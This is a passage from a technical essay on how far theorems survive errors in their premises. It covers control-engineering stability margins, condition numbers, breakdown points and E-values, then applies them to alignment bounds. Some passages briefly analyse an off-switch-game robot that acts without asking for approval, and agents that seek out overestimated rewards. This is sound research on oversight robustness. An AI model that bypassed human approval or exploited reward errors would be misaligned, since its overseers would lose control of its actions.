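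Contributors soon lowered the factor to 698 and then to 96, and one proved that it can't be below 1.948. Lorell expects the best value to lie between about 2 and 5, and wants a proof that people can follow and that constructs the latent. A smaller factor is desirable partly because a proof with a nearly optimal constant would probably reveal more about why the theorem is true. Whether a given factor is small enough to use depends on the measured errors. The contributor who proved the lower limit also proved a version of the theorem for more than two observations, with a bound that depends on their number.

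Because the theorem bounds only the total error, a deterministic latent may have a smaller redundancy error and a larger mediation error than the stochastic one, or the reverse. The theorem can't be strengthened to guarantee a deterministic latent whose mediation error is no larger than the stochastic one's and whose redundancy error is at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's. A counterexample uses the two bits that agree 89% of the time and a stochastic latent that reveals X with probability 1% and otherwise reveals nothing. This latent has a mediation error of 0.495 bits and redundancy errors totaling 0.005 bits. The constant latent has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, which is 0.005 bits too high, and every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.5 bits, 100 times the stochastic latent's. This ratio grows without bound as the probability of revealing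 X approaches zero. But if the theorem allows the mediation error to increase by any fixed amount, the constant latent qualifies once that probability is small enough, and the counterexample no longer works.

None of these factors applies when the other premise, that the two agents make the same predictions, holds only approximately. Suppose both agents observe the two ends of a channel that carries a million random bits. One is almost certain that the channel works perfectly and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to its output being pure noise, and the other has these probabilities reversed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is less than 50 bits in either direction. The whole message is a natural latent for the first agent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit, and a constant is an equally good one for the second. Their latents therefore differ by a million bits,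 and with longer messages and smaller probabilities, the ratio of this difference to the divergence can be made arbitrarily large.

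## Stability margins in control engineering and what alignment can borrow

Control engineers routinely require explicit tolerances in their designs. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes the military specification for piloted aircraft, which requires *stability margins* to allow for errors in the mathematical model, changing conditions, wear and mistakes in maintenance. A stability margin is the size of the smallest modelling error, in a stated class, that would make a feedback system unstable.

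### Gain margin and phase margin

A feedback loop measures what a system, which engineers call the *plant*, is doing and uses the measurement to correct it. Suppose a plant's deviation x from its target grows by itself at a rate of x per second, like a pole starting to topple, and a controller pushes back with strength kx. The deviation then changes at a rate of (1 − k)x, so it dies out if k is above 1. In this example, k is 2.

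If the real push is m times as strong as the designer thinks, the rate becomes (1 − 2m)x, and the loop is stable for every m above 1/2. This range is the loop's *gain margin*.

Delay can also destabilize a loop, because a late correction may push in the same direction as the deviation. Engineers express this lag as *phase*, where 360° is one full cycle of an oscillation. The *phase margin* is the smallest extra lag that makes the loop unstable. Here it is 60°, or about 0.6 seconds of delay.

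Both margins measure how far a complex number L stays from −1. L describes how the size and phase of a sine wave change when it travels once around the loop, and it depends on the wave's frequency ω. For this loop, L = 2/(iω − 1). If L = −1 at some frequency, the wave comes back the same size but reversed, the controller subtracts it, and the oscillation keeps itself going.

### The guarantee for optimal state feedback

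The choice of k = 2 comes from optimal control. A *linear-quadratic regulator* minimizes the total over time of qx² + u², where u is the push and q is a weight the designer chooses. For this plant the best k is 1 + √(1 + q), which approaches 2 as q goes to zero.

MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) states that any such regulator with a single control input stays stable if its gain halves or grows without limit, and has a phase margin of at least 60°. These margins hold because optimality keeps L at least 1 away from −1 at every frequency.

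- A gain error m can cause instability only if L = −1/m at some frequency. For every m above 1/2, the point −1/m is less than 1 away from −1, so L never reaches it.
- A pure phase error can cause instability only where L has size 1. A point of size 1 that is at least 1 away from −1 is at least 60° around the circle from it.

According to Safonov and Fan's *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (1997), P. K. Wong proved the gain result for plants with several inputs in 1975, and Michael Safonov and Michael Athans added the phase result a year later. For such plants, however, the guarantee depends on the form of the weight on the controls. Lehtomaki and colleagues describe an optimal regulator that has a different kind of weight and vanishingly small gain margins.

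### Doyle's counterexample

The guarantee also assumes that the controller can measure the plant's whole state. Usually it can't, so engineers add an estimator that is optimal for the assumed noise. This combination, called LQG control, disappointed the people who first tried it on realistic problems. Safonov and Fan recount that an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas.

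In 1978, John Doyle showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins. His counterexample is a plant with two state variables, where x₁ changes at the rate x₁ + x₂ + w and x₂ at the rate x₂ + u + w. Here u is the control input and w is noise of intensity σ. The controller measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1, and minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

1. The optimal push is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q).
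2. Whenever the measurement differs from its predicted value, the optimal estimator adds d times the difference to both estimates, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).
3. If the real push is m times the intended one, stability requires 1 + (1 − m)df to be positive, so m must be below 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 1, both d and f are about 4.24, and the loop becomes unstable if the push is 5.6% too strong or about 8% too weak. If the controller measured both variables, the loop would stay stable with a push 52% too weak or any amount too strong.

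| q and σ | Gain increase that destabilizes the loop |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

Optimality for a model does not guarantee any particular tolerance of errors in that model. Every controller in the table is optimal for its model and tolerates some error, but no single amount of error is safe for all of them. Similarly, no single human error rate was safe for every robot in the off-switch game.

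Doyle suggested designing the estimator for fictitious noise, which gives up some optimality for the original noise. If the designer assumes that the noise enters only through x₂ with an intensity of 10¹², the loop stays stable for any m between about 0.47 and 167.

### The small-gain theorem

Real modelling errors usually involve more than one wrong number. For example, a sensor may lag at high frequencies, or a wing may flex. The *small-gain theorem* covers errors that vary with frequency. If two stable linear systems feed into each other and the product of their largest amplifications is below 1, the loop is stable because every signal shrinks on each trip around it.

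To apply the theorem, we treat the modelling error as one system and the rest of the loop as the other:

1. Write the real response as 1 + δ times the modelled one. Assume that δ is stable and has size at most r at every frequency, but is otherwise unknown.
2. Calculate how much the rest of the loop amplifies a signal that leaves the error and returns to it. This is the size of L/(1 + L).
3. If the largest such amplification is T, the loop tolerates every error with r below 1/T.

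For the toppling plant, L/(1 + L) = 2/(iω + 1), whose magnitude peaks at 2 when ω = 0, so the loop tolerates any error smaller than 50%. For Doyle's loop with q = σ = 1, T is 17.9 and the tolerance is 5.6%. Both tolerances are tight for this class of errors. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance* notes that the method lets engineers reason about uncertainty without knowing the exact perturbation, so it also covers errors that an adversary chooses within the limit.

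This kind of error is *unstructured*, meaning we limit only its size. A *structured* description also specifies where errors can occur, which can greatly change how much error a loop tolerates. Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example with two commands and two outputs, where the second command also affects the first output. On a standard plot, the loop appears to have a phase margin of 106° and no upper limit on the gain. Suppose the second command's effect on the first output is 1,000 times as strong as the commands' direct effects. If each command has a separate error, the loop tolerates errors of almost 200% in both. But if slightly more than 0.4% of the first command leaks into the second with its sign reversed, the loop becomes unstable. For unstructured errors, the small-gain theorem gives a tolerance of about 0.35%.

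Testing one error at a time can miss failures that several errors cause together. The military specification tells engineers to vary the gain and phase in one feedback path while holding the others fixed. Lehtomaki and colleagues object that a change in an aircraft's speed or altitude alters the effect of all its control surfaces at once. In 1982 Doyle introduced the *structured singular value*, which is the reciprocal of the margin when several errors act together in known places.

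### The gap metric

Suppose one plant's output grows by 0.1% per second when left alone, and another's shrinks by 0.1% per second. After two hours, the first output is more than a thousand times its starting value and the second is almost zero. But if a controller applies negative feedback with a gain of 1, deviations in both plants decay at almost the same rate, 0.999 per second in the first and 1.001 in the second.

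The *gap metric* measures the distance between plants in a way that reflects how they behave under feedback, on a scale from 0 to 1. MathWorks' *gapmetric* gives a distance of only 0.0021 for these two plants. In another MathWorks example, two stable plants settle at the same level, but one has an extra lag of about an eighth of a second, and their distance is 0.61. With a feedback gain of 100, the plant with the extra lag overshoots by about 63% and oscillates, while the other moves smoothly to its new level.

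The metric comes with a matching stability margin b. Its reciprocal is the largest amplification of disturbances at the plant's input and output. If a controller C has margin b(P₁, C) with one plant, then for a second plant at distance g,

arcsin b(P₂, C) ≥ arcsin b(P₁, C) − arcsin g.

In MathWorks's worked example, the first margin is 0.196 and the distance is 0.139. The second margin must therefore be at least 0.058, and it is actually about 0.10.

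El-Sakkary explains in *The Gap Metric* why the gap metric is the right kind of distance. Any metric in which small changes in the plant always cause small changes in the stable closed loop, and vice versa, must have the same convergent sequences of plants as the gap metric. Khong, Cantoni and Jönsson bound the change in the closed loop from above and below using a distance closely related to the gap.

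The distance still depends on the choice of units. If we rescale the input so that each unit has a thousandth of its previous effect, the distance between the growing and shrinking plants rises from 0.0021 to 1, the maximum. A controller with a gain of 1 in the new units is too weak to stabilize the growing plant. MathWorks therefore advises designers to weight the signals before using the metric.

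### Adaptive controllers that were proved stable

An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own gains while it runs. By 1980, researchers had proved several such algorithms stable for plants with unknown coefficients. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) examined a premise these proofs shared, that the designer knows the plant's *relative degree*, roughly the number of integrations between the control and the output. An earlier version, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), argued that no real plant meets such a premise, because the model always leaves out some fast dynamics.

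Their simulated plant had a relative degree of 3, but the controller's design assumed 1. The omitted part was a lag that died away in a fraction of a second. With a fixed feedback gain, the plant would be stable for any gain up to about 17. The adaptive controller started at 0.65, and the simulations went as follows:

| Target | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
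| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | slow drift, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3 | slower drift, then unstable |

The gain drifts because its adjustment rule multiplies the tracking error by the measured output and accumulates the result. A sinusoidal disturbance appears in both signals, so their product contains the square of a sine, which averages one half rather than zero. The gain therefore keeps growing while the output looks settled, and eventually becomes too high for the real plant to remain stable.

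Rohrs and colleagues found that a persistent disturbance destabilizes the loop in a time inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. A disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long, but it still destabilizes the loop. The stability theorem's conclusion therefore fails under arbitrarily small persistent disturbances, and a short test would not reveal the problem.

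In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström gave a different explanation. A constant target provides enough information to determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two, so they can drift together along a curve. Åström recommended using a target that varies strongly enough at low frequencies, or switching off adaptation when the data are uninformative. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that richer signals can produce some tolerance, but warned that it may be extremely small. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, a later work by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, shows that keeping the adjustable parameters within set limits gives robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose whole state is measurable.

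### Robust controllers with fragile coefficients

A controller that tolerates errors in the plant can still fail because of errors in its own coefficients. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, showed by examples that standard methods for optimal and robust design can produce controllers that become unstable when their coefficients change by vanishingly small amounts.

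One example is a controller designed to maximize the gain increase that a loop can tolerate. It tolerates a gain 3.5 times too high but fails if the gain is 0.08% too low. Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, report that the original calculation was inaccurate, but even the corrected controller fails when the gain is 0.35% too low. They attribute this fragility to the objective, which increases tolerance in one direction by reducing it in the other. A design that balances the two directions tolerates gains from 0.75 to 1.50 times the nominal value, and errors of up to 14.2% in every coefficient.

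The apparent fragility of another controller, for a magnetic suspension system, comes mostly from how it was measured. Keel and Bhattacharyya calculated a tolerance of 1.5 × 10⁻¹³%. They treated the 14 coefficients as one vector and divided the length of the smallest destabilizing change by the length of that vector. The ratio is tiny because the largest coefficient is about 8 × 10¹⁷, while almost all of the destabilizing change is an 80% reduction in a coefficient of about 1,468. Moreira and Basilio found a tolerance of 6.58% when every coefficient can change by the same percentage.

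Pertti Mäkilä had already objected, in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), that the problem was well known, came from poorly chosen examples and was easy to fix by changing the optimization criteria. His objection seems right about those examples, but a designer has to know that coefficient errors matter before choosing criteria that limit them.

### What transfers to alignment

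The most useful habit to borrow is probably declaring an uncertainty set before proving anything. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe such a set as all plants of the form P₀ + WΔ, where P₀ is the model, Δ is any stable system with amplification at most 1, and the weight W describes how the possible error changes with frequency.

An alignment theorem could likewise let the permitted reward error κ(s) vary with the state s, with a lower limit in well-tested states. If K(π) is the expected discounted sum of κ(s) along a policy π, then the learned and true returns of π differ by at most K(π). If an agent maximizes the learned reward minus κ(s), its objective never exceeds the true return, and for the best policy π\* it falls below the true return by at most 2K(π\*). Its regret is therefore at most 2K(π\*).

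For example, suppose κ is 0.01 in well-tested states and 0.5 elsewhere, and γ = 0.99. If the best policy spends 99% of its discounted time in well-tested states, the regret is at most 2.98. The uniform limit of 0.5 would give a bound of 100, which is vacuous if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A margin can also be a design target. In the off-switch game, for example, a penalty of 0.5 means that even a robot certain of the action's value tolerates a 5% error rate in the person's decisions. But the flight-control example is a reason to vary several premises together. In the off-switch game, the tolerance falls to 2.5% if the action is worth ±20 instead of ±10. An error rate of 3% is harmless at the original stakes, and doubling the stakes is harmless if the person makes no mistakes, but the two changes together make the robot act without asking.

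The gap metric is an example of choosing a distance to fit the conclusion. Papageorgiou and Lanzon (2006) note that every such distance between plants comes with its own stability margin. The STARC distances between reward functions play a similar role for regret because they bound regret from both sides. A conclusion such as "the agent waits for approval" needs a different distance. The distance between two networks' weights is a poor candidate, because reordering the hidden units can change the weights greatly without changing the output.

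Trained models mainly lack a worst-case limit on the error. If a plant is linear, its responses to sine waves determine its response to every other input, so engineers can measure it at a range of frequencies and limit the error at the frequencies in between. Language models are not linear, and their responses to one set of prompts do not limit how they can respond to a different prompt.

Stability is also a much weaker goal than alignment. A thermostat that reads three degrees too high can keep a room's temperature stable but three degrees too cold. Similarly, a training process can converge reliably on a proxy reward that differs from what people want.

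### Recent proposals

Several recent works apply control theory to alignment more directly. *Out of Control* (2025) calls for formal control theory in alignment, and *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) applies feedback to a model's internal activations. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes research that treats language models as dynamical systems and studies whether inputs can steer their internal states, whether those states can be inferred from outputs, and whether the system is stable. Applying an answer from a simplified model of the network to the network itself requires a bound on the simplification error.

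*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes training from human feedback as a control loop in which the language model is the plant and the reward model supplies the feedback signal. In these terms, a faulty reward model is like a faulty sensor in a thermostat, and controlling the measured reward more closely does not correct the fault.

The same survey discusses controllers that act while a model is in use, including *control barrier functions*. Suppose a score h is at least 0 for acceptable text. A filter could allow a next word only if the new score is at least 0.9 times the current one. If the score starts at 0 or above, it never falls below 0, provided some allowed word always exists.

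For a language model, the effect of adding a word to the text is known exactly, so the uncertainty is in the score. If the learned score h can be wrong by up to 0.2, the filter guarantees only that the true score stays above −0.2. Using h − 0.2 in place of h restores the guarantee that the true score stays above 0, but the filter then rejects some acceptable text. The error must be at most 0.2 for every text the filter might allow, not just on average.

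*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models alignment with an equation. The degree of alignment τ, between 0 and 1, changes at a rate of T − τ(T + D), where T is the effort spent on verification and D is the pressure to drift. For constant T and D, the paper proves that τ converges to T/(T + D). With T = 1 and D = 0.25, this is 0.8. Underestimating D is not a serious problem here, since τ still converges to 0.77 if D is actually 0.3.

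Unmodelled dynamics are more dangerous. Suppose an organization adjusts its verification effort T to the measured alignment τ, raising T by 0.1 for every 0.01 that τ falls below 0.8. The loop is stable if there is no delay, but if the measurements are more than about 1.4 time units old, small deviations from 0.8 turn into growing oscillations. The convergence proof does not cover this case because it assumes that T is constant.

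## Condition numbers and breakdown values

A stability margin measures the robustness of a feedback loop as a single number that an engineer can put in a specification. Numerical analysts and statisticians use similar numbers. A *condition number* is the factor by which a problem can magnify a small relative error in its data, and a *breakdown value* is the smallest departure from the assumptions at which a conclusion can fail.

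### Two almost parallel lines

The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. Changing the right-hand sides to 2.0002 and 2.0008 changes the solution to x = 1.4002, y = 0.6. If we treat each pair of numbers as a vector, the right-hand sides have changed by 0.01% of their length and the solution by 40%. On a graph, the equations are two almost parallel lines, so a slight shift in one moves the crossing point a long way.

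The coefficient matrix A has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.001). Its condition number is ‖A‖ × ‖A⁻¹‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. Here ‖A‖ is about 2.0005 and ‖A⁻¹‖ is about 2,000.5, so the condition number is about 4,000, and a relative error of 0.0001 can become 0.4.

That is the worst case. If both right-hand sides rise by 0.0002, an error of the same size, the solution moves only to x = 1.0002, y = 1.

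*What Is a Condition Number?* (Higham, 2020) defines the condition number in general as the largest ratio of the relative change in the output to the relative change in the input, in the limit where the input change shrinks to zero. For a function f of one number x, this is |xf′(x)/f(x)|. For the natural logarithm it is 1/|ln x|, which is about 100 at x = 1.01, so an error of 0.1% in x changes the logarithm by about 10%.

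Because the condition number is defined as a limit, it is reliable only for small errors. If the matrix's coefficients have a relative error of 0.0001, the inverse can change by 67%, although the condition number gives 40%. If the relative error is 0.00025, the matrix may have no inverse.

### Distance to the nearest ill-posed problem

A matrix without an inverse is *singular*. For two equations, this means that the lines are parallel or identical. Changing each entry of A by about 0.00025, some up and some down, is enough to make it singular. Relative to the size of A, the distance to the nearest singular matrix is the reciprocal of the condition number, and this is true of every invertible matrix. *Condition number and matrices* (2017) starts its proof from a vector that a singular matrix sends to zero:

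1. If E is singular, then Ex = 0 for some nonzero vector x.
2. Hence Ax = (A − E)x, and so x = A⁻¹(A − E)x.
3. The right side is at most ‖A⁻¹‖ × ‖A − E‖ times as long as x, so ‖A − E‖ is at least 1/‖A⁻¹‖.

Some singular matrix lies at exactly this distance, and dividing by ‖A‖ gives the result.

A problem is *ill-posed* if its condition number is infinite. According to *A Theory of Complexity, Condition and Roundoff* (2014), Jim Demmel searched systematically for links between condition numbers and the distance to ill-posed problems. *On condition numbers and the distance to the nearest ill-posed problem* (1987) reports a simple reciprocal relationship between the two for many problems in numerical analysis. For example, computing the logarithm is ill-posed at x = 1, and at x = 1.01, a distance of 0.01 away, the condition number is about 100. Peter Bürgisser and Felipe Cucker's textbook *Condition*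 (2013) analyses numerical algorithms largely in these terms. The reciprocal distance can also be a rough guide to the condition number when no exact relationship has been proved, as *Condition numbers in multiview geometry, instability in relative pose estimation, and RANSAC* (2023) suggests for working out camera positions from photographs.

James Renegar applied the idea to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution. *On the Grassmann condition number* (2016) explains that such a problem is well posed if all small enough changes to the coefficients leave its answer the same. Renegar's distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the problem ill posed. For example, suppose the question is whether there is a nonzero number x for which x and 0.01x are both at least 0. Any positive x works, but no x works if the coefficient 0.01 drops below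 0, so the distance is 0.01. This definition uses no derivative, and the distance is itself a breakdown value for the answer "yes".

The link between a problem's condition number and its distance from an ill-posed problem depends on which errors are possible. A matrix with 1 and 10⁻¹⁰ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a condition number of 10¹⁰. But if each entry can be wrong by at most 1% of its own value, the zeros stay zero, and each unknown in a linear system with this matrix is wrong by only about 1%. *Componentwise* condition numbers measure sensitivity to this kind of error. Least-squares problems fit a few unknowns to many equations. *Ill-conditionedness needs not be componentwise near to ill-posedness for least squares problems* (Rump, 1999) shows that a badly conditioned least-squares problem need not be close to an ill-posed one when distance is measured componentwise.

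A large condition number is also hard to know exactly. Higham notes that for several common problems, the condition number of the condition number is approximately the condition number itself. If we know the entries of A only to within a relative error of 0.0001, its condition number could be anywhere from about 2,900 to 6,700.

### Backward error

A wrong answer can come from a bad method or a sensitive problem. We can tell which from the *backward error*, the smallest relative change to the data that would make the computed answer exactly right.

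Suppose one program returns x = 1.4, y = 0.6 for the original equations. This is 40% away from the true solution, but it exactly solves the equations with right-hand sides 2 and 2.0006, so its backward error is only 0.00014. If the data came from instruments accurate to 0.1%, no program could be expected to do better. A second program returns x = 1.1, y = 1.1. This is only 10% away from the true solution, but its backward error is also 10%, which is due to the program rather than the data.

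Higham's *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) gives a rule of thumb that the error in the answer is at most about the condition number times the backward error. For the first program, this product is about 0.57, and the actual error is 0.4.

James Wilkinson developed this kind of analysis in the 1950s and 1960s. Hammarling and Higham recount that during the Second World War he solved twelve equations on a desk calculator, expecting at most six correct figures, and was surprised when he substituted the solution back into the equations.

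The same reasoning works for agents. Suppose that in every state, each action an agent might take is at most 0.01 worse than the best one available. If we increase the reward for each of these actions by the amount it loses, the best achievable values stay the same and every action the agent takes becomes optimal. The agent is therefore exactly optimal for a reward function within 0.01 of the original. If a theorem's conclusion holds for every optimal policy of every reward function that close, it holds for this agent too, without a new proof. Low regret alone is not enough, because an agent with low regret can still make terrible choices in states it rarely reaches.

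Sometimes no change to the data makes the answer exact. For example, if each entry in a table is the product of a row number and a column number, then after the entries are rounded, there may be no row and column numbers that produce the table exactly. Similarly, a Boltzmann-rational person has some chance of taking every action, so no reward function makes the Boltzmann model exactly fit someone who never takes a particular action.

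### Breakdown points

Five people time the same task and record 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 minutes. The mean is 10.4 and the median is 10. If someone types 12,000 instead of 12, the mean jumps to 2,408 but the median stays at 10.

The *breakdown point* of an estimate is the smallest fraction of the data whose replacement can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of n values it is 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows. For the median it is about one half (three values out of five, for example).

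The mean is nevertheless well conditioned. If every recorded time is within 1% of the true one, the mean is within 1% of the true mean. Its condition number is 1 but its breakdown point is almost zero, because the condition number measures the effect of small errors in all the data, while the breakdown point concerns errors of any size in some of it. A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Replacing the 9 and one of the 10s with huge numbers moves the median from 10 to 12.

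### Hidden bias in matched studies

An *observational study* compares people who received some treatment with people who did not, without assigning the treatment at random. A *confounder* is a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome, such as a gene that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Researchers can match people on everything they measured, but the conclusion that the treatment causes the outcome still assumes that no unmeasured confounder explains the difference in outcomes.

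Paul Rosenbaum's method relaxes this premise. As *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) explains, the odds of receiving the treatment may differ between two people in the same matched set by at most a factor of Γ. A randomized experiment has Γ = 1. For each Γ, the analyst calculates the largest possible *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment has no effect.

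One well-known data set contains 36,975 pairs of a smoker and a similar non-smoker. In 122 pairs, exactly one of the two had lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. If smoking had no effect, the smoker would be the one with cancer with probability at most Γ/(1 + Γ) in each of the 122 pairs, which gives:

| Γ | Largest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.023 |
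| 5.5 | 0.052 |
| 7 | 0.23 |

The *sensitivity value* is the Γ at which the largest p-value passes a chosen limit. For a limit of 5%, it is just under 5.5. Smaller biases can't explain the result at that level, and larger ones could do so only if they were arranged in the most damaging way.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) gives another way to read this number. If smoking had no effect, we could be 95% confident that at least one matched pair has a hidden bias above the sensitivity value. The study therefore supports a causal effect only if such a bias is implausible. One extreme pair among thousands may be plausible even if the typical pair has little bias, so it helps to study quantiles of the bias as well as its maximum.

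### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a number that also takes account of how strongly the confounder affects the outcome. A *risk ratio* R is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. Suppose an unmeasured confounder multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most a, and any level of it is at most b times as common in one group as in the other. It can then inflate the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most ab/(a + b − 1). The *E-value* is the common value of a and b at which this factor equals R. Setting E²/(2E − 1) = R and solving gives

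E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

For R = 2, E is about 3.4. If a and b are both below 3.4, the confounder can't explain away the whole association. If only one is below 3.4, it may still do so if the other is large enough. With b = 2.5, for example, a = 6 is enough. If b is 2 or less, no value of a is enough.

VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. In one study, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 8.7. The E-value is about 7.3 for the estimate but 3.0 for the lower limit.

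The E-value and the p-value measure different things. A study linking breastfeeding to a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia had a p-value below 0.001 and an E-value of 1.8. Another study linked breastfeeding to half the odds of ovarian cancer, with a higher p-value of 0.006 but also a higher E-value of 3.4. The leukaemia association is less likely to be due to chance, but a weaker confounder could explain it.

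### Criticism of the E-value

In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) object that the E-value is almost a linear function of the effect estimate and so adds no information. In *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) also say that it only transforms the estimate, but argue that the new scale is more useful because few people can do the conversion in their heads.

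In a simulation, Sjölander and Greenland (2022, *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*) used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study painkillers and later psychiatric diagnoses. They treated 14 measured factors as the only confounders so they could calculate the true bias.

| | No factors controlled | All 14 controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| Bias | 7% | 0 |
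| E-value | 1.79 | 1.57 |

The biased analysis has the higher E-value because its risk ratio is higher. Without controls, the confounders' true strengths were 9.93 and 261, far above 1.79, but they caused a bias of only 7%. Each strength is the maximum over all combinations of the 14 factors, so rare combinations can make it very large.

VanderWeele and colleagues had already replied to this kind of objection. Adjusting for a coarser version of a confounder often removes nearly all of the bias, and the coarser version has much weaker associations. In their example, one of the confounder's associations has infinite strength and the other has a strength of 55.6. Sorting the confounder into five categories reduces these to 2.17 and 1.55, and adjusting for the categories leaves a bias of less than 1%. The E-value can therefore still serve as a rough guide, but the analyst has to judge the strength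 of a simplified confounder that nobody has measured.

In practice, few people make this judgement. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found that only 19 of 87 papers that reported E-values related them to the strength of confounders expected in their field. Researchers' conclusions about confounding evidently depended little on the E-value, since the median was 1.82 where they thought confounding was unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it was likely.

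VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people can misuse E-values, but they decline to set a universal cut-off. They recommend naming possible confounders and comparing the E-value with the associations of factors that the study measured. For example, an E-value of 2 is more reassuring for deaths from all causes than for suicide, because several known factors multiply the risk of suicide by five or more.

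### Calculating these numbers for an alignment theorem

Consider again the theorem that an agent optimal for the correct reward function has no regret. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with true rewards of 1 and 1 − g, the discount factor is 0.99, and each learned reward can be wrong by up to e. When the learned rewards are exact, the departure from the assumption and the regret are both zero, so relative changes are undefined. We can instead use an absolute condition number, which is the limit of the worst-case regret divided by e as e shrinks to zero.

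The agent chooses correctly as long as e is below g/2. Beyond that, it can lose g at every step, or 100g in total.

| Gap g | Condition number | Breakdown value | Regret just beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |

The condition number is useless here, because regret stays at zero and then jumps. The distance to the nearest ill-posed problem is more informative. The ill-posed problems here are ties between the two actions, and the distance to the nearest tie is the breakdown value, g/2. But the last row has both the smallest breakdown value and the smallest loss just beyond breakdown, so a theorist should also report that loss.

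A local condition number can also be too pessimistic. For the machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks, multiplying the condition number by a 1% chance of breaking gives about twice the real loss. A bound that covers the whole range of departures is better to report when one is available.

Often nobody can calculate a breakdown value exactly, but a proof can give a lower bound and a counterexample an upper bound. For the conclusion "regret is at most 1", the general bound 2e/(1 − γ) implies a breakdown value of at least 0.005. The conclusion fails for e just above 0.005 in an environment with g slightly above 0.01, so no larger lower bound holds for all environments. In the environment with g = 0.1, however, the conclusion holds up to e = 0.05.

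When a theorem has several premises, its breakdown value depends on the combination of departures, as with the two strengths of a confounder. Suppose we want regret to be at most 5 when the agent plans in a learned model. Using the earlier bound with γ = 0.99, the planning error alone could be 5, the reward error alone 0.025, or the transition error alone 0.00025. If all three errors are that large at once, the bound rises to 15. The bound adds the errors' contributions, so if all three are the same fraction of their separate limits, that fraction can be at most a third. This maximum fraction is the counterpart of the E-value, and the theorist should publish it with the formula so that readers can try other combinations.

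None of these numbers describes a particular trained model. A breakdown value of 0.05 is reassuring only if there is reason to think the reward error is smaller. Epidemiologists can sometimes hope that a real confounder does less damage than the worst case, but an agent that searches for high rewards tends to find the actions whose rewards are overestimated. Comparing the breakdown value with known errors helps, as it does for E-values. For example, if two reward models trained on different people's ratings differ by 0.2 on some action, at least one is wrong by 0.1 or more, so a breakdown value of 0.05 is little reassurance. Even if the two models agree, they may share an error.

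## Putting measured numbers into a bound

A correct bound can still be vacuous. Checking for this takes three steps:

1. Insert measured values, or at least values that are realistic for the system.
2. Compare the result with the best limit available without the theorem. For a probability this is 1, and for a classifier it may be the error rate of random guessing. The size of the quantity matters too, since the world-model bound's error of 0.02 is little help with a probability of 0.01.
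3. Look for an example that meets the premises and comes close to the bound. If one exists, only stronger premises or a different conclusion can help. If nobody can find one, the proof may be wasteful.

### Ten nats of divergence

Suppose training has moved a policy to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) from its starting point, and we want to know how much its behaviour can have changed. *Pinsker's inequality* limits the total variation distance to √(D/2), where D is the divergence. For 10 nats this is √5, or about 2.24, which is vacuous because total variation can't exceed 1.

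The *Bretagnolle–Huber inequality* instead gives √(1 − e^(−D)), which is always below 1. For 10 nats it is 0.99998, so the bound is valid but nearly uninformative. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter up to 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter beyond that.

A tighter inequality would not help, because a divergence of 10 nats is enough for an almost complete change of behaviour. Suppose the starting policy takes some action with probability e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000, and the trained policy always takes it. The divergence is then exactly 10 nats, and the total variation is 0.99995.

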